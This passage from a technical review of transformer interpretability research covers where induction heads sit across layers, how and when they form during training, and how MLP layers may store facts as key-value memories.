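Kapl and colleagues studied a training method that moves heads more directly. In depth growth, a model starts out shallow and gains layers by duplication. Theirs began with four layers and repeatedly copied the middle four until it had 36. With layers numbered from zero, a head in layer 2 spreads as follows:

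1. The first duplication copies all four layers, so the head is now in layers 2 and 6.
2. The second copies layers 2 to 5 and inserts the copies after layer 5. The copy of layer 2 becomes layer 6, and the old layer 6 becomes layer 10. The head is now in layers 2, 6 and 10.
3. Each later duplication adds another copy, until the head is in every fourth layer from 2 to 34.

The copies train independently after each duplication, so they could have lost their original function, but many kept it. In the finished model, the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (the top 2%) descended from four ancestors. Ten of the twelve came from two of these ancestors, both in layer 2 of the original four-layer model. Strong heads recurred at the same head number, spaced by multiples of four layers. An ordinary model with the same depth and training data showed no such pattern.

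In the four-layer model, the two main ancestors were in the third layer, at a relative depth of 0.75. In the finished model, that layer is at 0.08 and the last copy is at 0.97. The position of an induction head in a grown model therefore reflects how the model was built more than the depth at which induction works best. Function-vector heads also recurred, and two ancestors produced six of the top twelve.

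A looped model applies some of its layers more than once. The one Kapl and colleagues trained has ten ordinary layers, then a block of eight layers that runs twice, then ten more, so each forward pass applies 36 layers using 28 distinct ones. Heads with high prefix-matching scores recurred across the two passes, so the same head weights operate at two depths, eight layers apart.

The grown and looped models also relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of these heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models, although removing function-vector heads still did more damage. For tokens late in a text, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads. The researchers trained each model only once, so the size of these differences could vary between runs.

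### Does latent attention force the heads into one layer?

The five induction heads found in *Through the Bottleneck* are all in layer 12 of a small model with 24 layers and 114 million parameters. A single model of this size is weak evidence that latent attention causes induction heads to form close together. The study did not train a matching model with ordinary attention, so some other feature of the model or its training could be responsible. It also scored heads on 50 passages of simple children's stories rather than random tokens, and the five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25.

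Ordinary attention can produce the same arrangement, though latent attention may make it more likely. In a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post about a GPT-Neo model the size of GPT-2 Small, Arthur Conmy reported four heads with the induction attention pattern, all in layer 6 of 12. Removing three of the four lowered the loss, which is another reason not to infer a head's effect from its attention pattern alone.

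### Symbolic induction heads

Some heads seem to continue an abstract pattern instead of a sequence of particular tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a rule and asked it to complete a third. For instance, after "pen cup pen" and "dog sun dog", "hat map" should continue with "hat". An ordinary induction head can't solve this, because "map" hasn't appeared earlier and so there is no successor to copy. The model was right 95% of the time.

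To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched outputs between prompts in which the same token played different roles. The sequences "pen cup pen" and "cup pen pen" both end in "pen", but the first follows the pattern ABA and the second ABB. If moving a head's output from one prompt to the other makes the model follow the other rule, that output carries the abstract role and not just the word. The results suggested three stages:

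- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out each token's role in the pattern.
- In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads predict the role that comes next.
- In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills this role.

Removing the top heads of any of these types quickly drove the probability of the correct answer towards zero. Removing other heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were gone.

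The symbolic induction heads are mostly not the heads that prefix matching identifies, as the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with a function-vector score, and the researchers concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. That correlation may be inflated because both scores came from the same ABA and ABB tasks. Still, the symbolic induction heads' intermediate position fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads are slightly deeper than ordinary induction heads.

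### Heads that match a pattern and suppress it

In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that an induction head would copy, but make it less likely. They aren't induction heads under the two-part definition, but a score based only on attention doesn't distinguish them from induction heads.

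Such heads also occur in shallower models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined them in a task where a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, ranked first both for suppressing the repeated name and for suppressing the next token in repeated random sequences. It sits at a relative depth of at least 0.83, much later than most induction heads.

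*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used a similar task to find the head that did most to favour the correct name in each of three models. These heads were in layer 8 of a model with 160 million parameters, layer 12 of one with 410 million and layer 11 of one with 1 billion. If the models have the same depths as the Pythia models of those sizes (12, 24 and 16 layers), the heads are at or beyond the middle in all three. But they attend to the repeated name itself, so they may not be prefix-matching heads.

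### Measured positions

Many of these studies report a region rather than exact layers. Where two relative depths appear for one layer, the first uses the layer number as printed, and the second applies if the numbering starts from zero.

| Model | Layers | Measure | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only models | 2–6 | Prefix matching | 1.0 | Olsson and colleagues |
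| Small models with MLPs | 5 and 6 | Prefix matching | More at about 0.8 | Olsson and colleagues |
| Large models with MLPs | 24 and 40 | Prefix matching | Mostly below 0.5 | Olsson and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL, one head | 48 | Attention and copying | 0.44 or 0.46 | Lieberum |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, one head | 32 | Attention and copying | 0.38 or 0.41 | Lieberum |
| Small GPT-Neo, four heads | 12 | Attention on repeated random tokens | 0.50 or 0.58 | Conmy |
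| Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 | 6–48 | Prefix matching, top 2% | Early-middle | Yin and Steinhardt |
| The same 12 models | 6–48 | Function-vector score, top 2% | Slightly deeper | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Four models of 7–8 billion parameters | 32 | Token copying, top 16 | Scattered, more often late | Feucht and colleagues |
| The same four models | 32 | Concept copying, top 16 | Mid-early | Feucht and colleagues |
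| Model first trained on separate English text | 12 | Prefix matching above 0.3 | 0.42, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 | Fittschen and colleagues |
| Depth-grown model | 36 | Prefix matching, top 2% | Recurring at multiples of 0.11 | Kapl and colleagues |
| Looped model | 36 (28 distinct) | Prefix matching, top 2% | Recurring 0.22 apart | Kapl and colleagues |
| Latent-attention model | 24 | Induction attention on stories | 0.54 | *Through the Bottleneck* |
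| Llama 3 70B, symbolic induction heads | 80 | Patching of abstract roles | Intermediate | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small, one suppressing head | 12 | Negative induction score | 0.83 or 0.92 | *Copy Suppression* |

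## When in training do induction heads form, and what sets the moment?

Induction heads form early in training. In transformers with at least two layers, every head's prefix-matching score stays low at first, and then a few heads' scores rise sharply within a small part of the run. The timing depends largely on batch size and sequence length. Model size seems to matter little, at least above about 50 million parameters.

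### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, several measurements changed together early in training. They called this a phase change and placed it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for their large models. Their detailed notes on the small models give an earlier range, about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

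Induction heads appeared in this window. The loss curve also had a bump here, where the loss fell more steeply than just before. Throughout the rest of training, the curve only flattened.

In-context learning, measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, improved at the same time. This drop was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) A drop of 0.15 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. A drop of 0.4 nats means it gives the right token about 1.5 times as much.

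The drop then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

The change is also visible in individual predictions. In the Harry Potter passage, the models became much better at finishing a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A head that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of a word would produce both effects.

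Changes in training settings don't seem to explain the window in which induction heads form. In the small models, weight decay changed only at about 5 billion tokens, after the window had closed. The learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window but doesn't match its length. Small models trained only on books showed the same pattern.

### Do induction heads cause the improvement?

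Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the previous token's key into the current one:

k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ squashes α to between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is close to 0, the key at B in the sequence "A B" is mostly the key of A, so a later A can attend to B without a previous-token head.

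If induction heads drive the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and it did. An ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. In two-layer models, smeared keys made both the heads and the improvement appear earlier. The researchers tested only one- and two-layer models and concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for the improvement, so larger models may also use other mechanisms.

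They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from small models at many points in training. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The results for small models with MLPs were similar but harder to interpret, because attention and MLP layers can produce an effect jointly. Removing one induction head in the six-layer MLP model had the opposite effect, which the researchers could not explain.

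The full-scale models had no ablations, and their timing data was coarse. Each model had 15 snapshots, except the 40-layer model, which had 14, and the number of training steps doubled from one snapshot to the next. For the models whose batch size stayed constant, this gives snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes can easily look simultaneous at that resolution.

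Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that induction heads and better in-context learning share a cause. During the phase change, a model might first learn to make one layer's heads use the output of another's. That would allow induction heads to form, along with other circuits that improve in-context learning.

### Why the change is sudden

Induction heads form abruptly, even though each training step changes the weights only slightly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in two-layer attention-only models trained on a small task. Each sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them.

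The models first plateaued at 50% accuracy, having learned to split their prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads appeared.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Unlike ablating a finished model, which shows which parts it uses, clamping shows which parts delay learning. They kept only one second-layer head active in these runs, which was enough to produce the sudden change.

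| Clamped from the start | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sudden change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
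| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The plateau mostly disappeared when the model had only one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that three sub-circuits interact: the previous-token step, the match between query and key, and the step that copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two. Copying helps the model little until it can also find the right token, even though copying itself looks easy.

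They illustrate the interaction with a toy model in which the output is the product of three learned quantities. In the simplest case these are single numbers, a, b and c, and their product should equal 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are both small, a hardly moves, and the same goes for the other two. Suppose all three start at 0.01:

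| Time (arbitrary units) | Each number | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 98.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 99.5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The output barely changes for the first 90 units of time, then makes most of its progress in the last few. If b and c are fixed at 1, which corresponds to clamping, a rises fastest at the start and reaches 0.73 after 1.3 units. The three numbers grow the whole time, and each one's growth speeds up the others', so no single event triggers the jump.

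The number of heads also affected the timing. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active, each head could eventually solve the task, but later than the full model did. Extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning even where the finished model doesn't need them. In the full model, the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and the other heads together could do the same without it.

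### Three quantities out of nineteen

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived similar dynamics mathematically. Their model also receives pairs of items and labels and must output the label of a repeated item. It has two attention layers with one head each, and it keeps the output of each layer in a separate part of the residual stream instead of adding them together. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the item vectors.

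They proved that, if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the training data, so it can't change the average gradient either. The same holds for the labels and positions. Each block of the weight matrices must therefore be zero or a combination of one or two fixed patterns, leaving 19 adjustable numbers in total.

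In experiments, only three of the 19 became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it in the first layer.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the matching label in the second layer.
- γ sends the label that the second layer retrieves to the output.

Together they make up an induction head, and they correspond closely to the three sub-circuits that Singh and colleagues found. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner.

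They then proved that the three quantities emerge in a fixed order, with γ first, β second and α last. An untrained attention head averages everything it can attend to, so with N pairs in the context, the average contains a small amount of the right label, proportional to 1/N. This gives the output weights a signal to learn from, so γ grows first, in a time proportional to N.

The untrained first layer also mixes a little of each item into the position of its label. The second layer can learn to match on this, but the signal is weaker by another factor of N, so β takes time proportional to N² to develop. Once β and γ are in place, training strongly favors precise attention in the first layer, and α soon follows. The total time is proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form.

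The order and the N² result rest on stronger assumptions than the count of 19. The proof assumes that only α, β and γ change, that all input vectors are perpendicular to one another, and that the query is always about the last pair. Real training violates all three conditions. The result shows how an induction head can form under ordinary gradient descent, but not that a language model learns the parts in the same order.

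### Batch size and context size

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on web text, varying the batch size (sequences per update) and the context size (tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models.

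For each model, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score: one for the flat start, one for the rise and one for the plateau. They defined the moment of emergence as the point where the first two lines meet. It therefore marks the start of the rise, when the heads are still weak. The best fit was

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before emergence, B is the batch size and C is the context size. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. When the researchers added model size to the equation, its estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

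Take a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. Then B^0.37 is about 2.79 and C^0.62 is about 73.5, so

U ≈ 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates

Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should form after about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. In three runs with these settings, they formed after about 3,200 updates on average, so the prediction was about 13% too low.

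With a batch of 512 instead of 16, the equation gives about 780 updates and 407 million tokens. The batch is 32 times as large, but the number of updates falls only by a factor of 3.6 and the number of tokens rises by a factor of 9, so neither number alone determines when the heads form. Larger batches give a better estimate of the gradient at each step, but the model still needs a certain number of steps.

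Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This overstates the accuracy, because both counts include the known number of tokens per update. A better test is predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit. The equation explained 77% to 93% of the variation in that test, which is still good for an equation with two inputs.

The equation is less accurate for the small models trained by Olsson and colleagues. Each update used about a million tokens in sequences of 8,192, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For these values, the equation predicts emergence at about 370 million tokens, but the phase change came between 1 and 3 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the equation predicts the start of the rise, while the observed range covers the whole phase change. The context was also four times as long as any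 used to fit the equation, and the learning rate was still warming up at the predicted point.

The effect of context size seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues, who found that a longer context delays induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study, and their explanation also fits here. A longer context in natural text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from, but also more wrong positions to attend to. In the artificial task, a longer context only adds wrong positions. In natural text, the extra tokens and repeated pairs seem to outweigh this disadvantage, at least for contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

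Forming induction heads earlier doesn't always produce a better final model. When training length was fixed at a billion tokens, increasing the batch size made induction heads form earlier, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger batch sizes.

### How much repetition the text needs

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads; their prefix-matching scores did not rise above what chance could produce. More than 95% of sequences this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would have almost nothing to predict.

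Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of the data. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a repeated token has the same successor as before. In the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

the last four tokens are all repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The second A has the same successor as the first, and so does the second E. The second B does not, and the final F has no successor. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

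They generated artificial text with different values of the two, using word-pair statistics from real web text, and trained 60 two-layer models on it. Induction heads formed only above a boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If half of all tokens are repeats, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20. It rises to 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and to 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. These values come from a smooth fit and are approximate. For example, at a frequency of 0.1, heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When repeated tokens had the same successor only 10% of the time, no amount of repetition produced induction heads.

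Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the data had both word categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. Well above the boundary, neither feature was necessary, but each word's successor did have to depend on the word itself, at least by the prefix-matching score.

More repetition in the training text made the heads' score rise more steeply but had no clear effect on when they emerged. The experiment used natural text, selected to vary the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair, and kept batch and context size constant.

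### Which training samples build the head?

A sudden change could mean that the model came across some especially useful text at that moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample z contributed to an induction head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences, ∇f is the direction to move the head's weights to increase f, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample z. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. The score is high if training on the sample pushes the weights towards better induction. It covers only the head's own weights, so it misses any help the sample gives through the previous-token head.

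The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries and meaningless strings. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form faster. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The scores eventually converged, so the high-influence samples affected how quickly the head formed more than the final result.

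In the 14-million-parameter model, the influential samples were spread evenly over the period when the head formed. Samples from the beginning, middle or end of this period also worked about equally well when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400–1,500. The researchers scored only samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, so they showed an even spread only within that window.

They also blocked the updates from a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose. They call the increase "non-trivial", which is a weaker claim than saying the head formed as fully as usual, but the result makes it unlikely that the head depends on a few rare samples.

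Chen and colleagues conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until it reaches a threshold. The toy model with three numbers shows how steady input can have this effect. The training text is about equally useful throughout, but the same sample moves the weights further once the other parts of the circuit are stronger, so the circuit's growth speeds up. The threshold can't be a simple count of tokens, though, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens required varies with the batch size.

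The retraining experiments also bear on the question of a shared cause. In-context learning (again measured by loss) improved more slowly when Chen and colleagues slowed the formation of induction heads, and faster when they sped it up. This is more direct evidence than observing the two together. Still, repetitive text could also train other circuits that use context, so induction heads may not account for the whole improvement.

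Very small models may form induction heads later than larger ones, which would limit the finding that model size doesn't affect the timing. All Pythia models use batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, for which the equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form after about 390 updates. The windows that Chen and colleagues chose for their analysis include this point for the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, but the window for the 14-million-parameter model only starts at step 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues included no model that small when they fitted the equation.

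### Induction heads that change function

An induction head can change function later in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of the Pythia models. Many of the heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had earlier scored highly for induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

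They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This is plausible, since a head that already finds the answers in earlier examples could then extract what those answers have in common. But the order in which the heads form doesn't prove it alone, since function-vector heads may form later just because they are harder to learn. A model might still develop them without induction heads to convert.

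Function-vector heads are deeper on average than induction heads, which suggests that the deeper induction heads are the ones that convert into function-vector heads. If so, the remaining induction heads will be somewhat shallower than the full set was just after the phase change. The layers where researchers find induction heads therefore depend on when in training they look, especially in small models that lose in-context learning as their weights memorise the task.

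### Do early layers settle first?

An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so one might expect the previous-token head to form first. Evidence from four Pythia models gives this some support. Chen and colleagues ended their analysis window for the previous-token head 100 steps before the one for the induction head in the three larger models, and 800 steps before it in the smallest. The previous-token head was one layer below the induction head in all four. However, the windows overlap, and they mark the periods the researchers analysed rather than exactly when the heads formed.

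Muşat and colleagues proved the opposite order for their simplified model, where the output weights develop first and the first layer's attention develops last. One possible reason, which neither group tested, is that attending to the previous token has no other use in their task. In ordinary text, the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone, so a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists.

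The clamping experiments don't settle the order either. They show that learning goes faster when the previous-token step is already in place, but it also goes faster when copying, which happens in the second layer, is already in place.

This evidence concerns only the parts of one circuit, and the rest of a layer may keep changing long after its previous-token head is stable. None of these experiments measured when whole layers stop changing, so it is still unclear whether early layers generally settle before later ones.

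## How can an MLP layer work as a memory?

Induction heads can't supply a fact that the prompt leaves out. The leading explanation for how a transformer recalls such facts is that its MLP layers store them in something like a lookup table. Some researchers treat each neuron as a separate memory, while others treat a whole weight matrix as one memory in which many facts overlap, so that no single neuron has to hold a fact.

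### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP as

MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP at one token position, K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Both matrices have one row per neuron. Neuron by neuron, the formula is

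MLP(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where cᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

For each neuron i, the row kᵢ is a key and the row vᵢ is a value. The better x matches kᵢ, the larger the coefficient cᵢ, and the more of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream.

Attention heads also have keys and values, but compute them from the prompt, while an MLP's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every prompt. Unlike attention weights, the MLP's coefficients don't have to sum to one, so many neurons can be strongly active at once. Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two matches to get each coefficient instead of using one, but the output is still a weighted sum of values.

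The formula holds for any MLP with this structure, even one with random weights. It shows that an MLP could work as a memory, but not that a trained one stores anything recognisable.

### Which texts activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each chosen neuron most.

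Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a topic. They found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 65–80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. For example:

- A neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes".
- A neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases".
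- A neuron in layer 13 responded to prefixes that end within a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".
- A neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16, at relative depths of about 0.63 and above. A second test, which didn't rely on human labels, supports this. Removing the last token from the top prefixes of 1,600 neurons changed the activation less in upper layers than in lower ones, so upper-layer neurons depend less on that exact token.

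However, the labels describe only the prefixes that activate each neuron most strongly. A typical prefix activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron must be active on at least a tenth of all text. A neuron whose top 25 prefixes are all about television must usually be active on something else. Only one student labelled each neuron, and people can see patterns that aren't there. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes research on BERT that traced such an illusion to quirks of the dataset, similarities between neighbouring embeddings, and mistakes by annotators.

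### What the values add

Geva and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's value predicts the token that follows its key's pattern. They applied the logit lens to each value to find its top-ranked token, then compared that token with the one that followed the neuron's top prefix.

The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values in the upper layers still favoured some other token. The clearest cases were common phrases. One neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next token in 92% of its top 50 prefixes, including one that ended in "owing in large".

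Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that values in early layers can have a clear meaning despite their low match rate. They looked at the 30 tokens that each value favoured most. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", among others. Such a value may not predict the exact next word, but it makes a group of related words more likely.

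If e is a word's unembedding vector, adding cv to the residual stream multiplies that word's probability by exp(c · e·v), before the softmax rescales the probabilities. With c = 2 and e·v = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7.

The researchers sampled ten values from every layer of the same 16-layer model and of a 12-layer GPT-2. Annotators linked 55% of the top tokens to a concept in the first model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. Values with recognisable concepts appeared at every depth. They also influence what the model writes, since increasing the weight of ten values in GPT-2 made its text almost 50% less toxic.

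The 2020 paper speculated that an MLP layer might veto the leading candidate for the next token. The later experiments suggest that it promotes other tokens instead. When a leading candidate lost its place, the strongest neurons had, on average, hardly changed its score, and it fell mainly because they had raised the scores of others.

Neither study tested whether a neuron holds a fact. A value that makes words for drinks more likely can help predict the next word in any sentence about a café, but recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle requires a link between a particular subject and a particular answer.

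### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons with such links. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions and fills in blanks, with prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron i, they calculated a score at the position of the blank:

score(i) = a · ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is its derivative. In effect, the method raises the activation from zero to a in 20 steps and adds up the changes in the answer's probability. If everything else stays fixed, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is the probability lost by switching the neuron off.

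A high score could also reflect grammar or wording, so the researchers used an average of about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

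The researchers adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average was between two and five neurons, so the small number isn't evidence that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The drop is partly a result of the method, which selects neurons by how much the answer depends on them. Text from the web provides more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 on text that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.02 on text that mentioned only the subject.

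In a small trial, the researchers also rewrote the values of about four neurons to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34% of the time, but never when they rewrote the values of random neurons instead.

### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". These neurons are in layers 10 and 9 (counting from zero), close to the top. Across a wider set of tests, neurons for grammar and for facts occupied the same layers and were about equally concentrated.

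Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which more often goes with plural nouns but can describe a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

Changing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice, even when it shifted the probabilities. In four tests of whether a determiner matches its noun, at most 5.2% of the answers flipped. Niu and colleagues also cite results from two larger models, where edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

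The results are good evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons holds a fact and determines the answer. They are weaker evidence against storage in MLPs generally, because a fact spread over hundreds of neurons would also survive changes to four of them. The disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to apply it consistently across synonyms and reversed statements, whereas a memory in the narrower sense only has to return the right answer to a particular input.

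### Patterns for the next token and facts about a subject

Studies of where models store facts have pointed to the lower, middle and final layers, as Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, observe. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things:

| Study | Model | Position | What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues (2020) | 16-layer Wikipedia model | End of each prefix | Patterns in the text and the token that follows | Semantic patterns mostly in 10–16, matches with the next token from 11 |
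| Dai and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | The blank | Effect on the probability of the answer | Mostly the top layers |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Last token of the subject | Recovery of the answer after restoring an activation | Strongest at 15 |

The first two studies looked at the position where the model makes its prediction. Few layers come after the upper ones, so it makes sense that neurons there affect the output directly. This would be true of grammar as well as facts, which may be why Niu and colleagues found both in the same layers. Dai and colleagues did not examine neurons at the subject's name, so they could not have found a fact that BERT recalls there.

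In the Space Needle prompt, an upper MLP at the token "downtown" might raise the probability of Seattle after a middle MLP at "le" has recalled the city. Knowledge neurons could therefore be found in the upper layers even if recall happens in the middle ones.

Recall could still happen at the position of the answer. Attention can bring "Ireland" and "capital" together at the blank by the upper layers of BERT, where an MLP could look up the combination. A knowledge neuron might be doing this lookup or only amplifying an answer that the model has already found, and its score is high in both cases.

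A memory may also be spread over many layers. Dankers and Titov trained 12-layer models on classification tasks in which 15% of the examples had wrong labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to retrain or replace seven to ten layers before one of the models completely forgot the wrong labels. Those labels aren't facts about the world, but the result shows that a transformer can spread what it memorises over much of its depth.

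### A whole matrix as the memory

Meng and colleagues took a different view of the MLP. They treated its second matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972. A matrix W stores a set of facts if

WK ≈ V

Each column of K now contains all the neuron activations that one subject produces, and the matching column of V contains the output that the layer should add for that subject. A key is therefore a pattern across all the neurons, rather than the weights of a single neuron as in the first view. The least-squares fit is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K.

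In this view, *SUIT* (2025) explains, the key identifies the subject, and the value contains both the relation and the attribute. At the last token of "Space Needle", the relation hasn't appeared yet, so the output may have to include several attributes, such as the landmark's city, height and age. This build-up of attributes is called subject enrichment.

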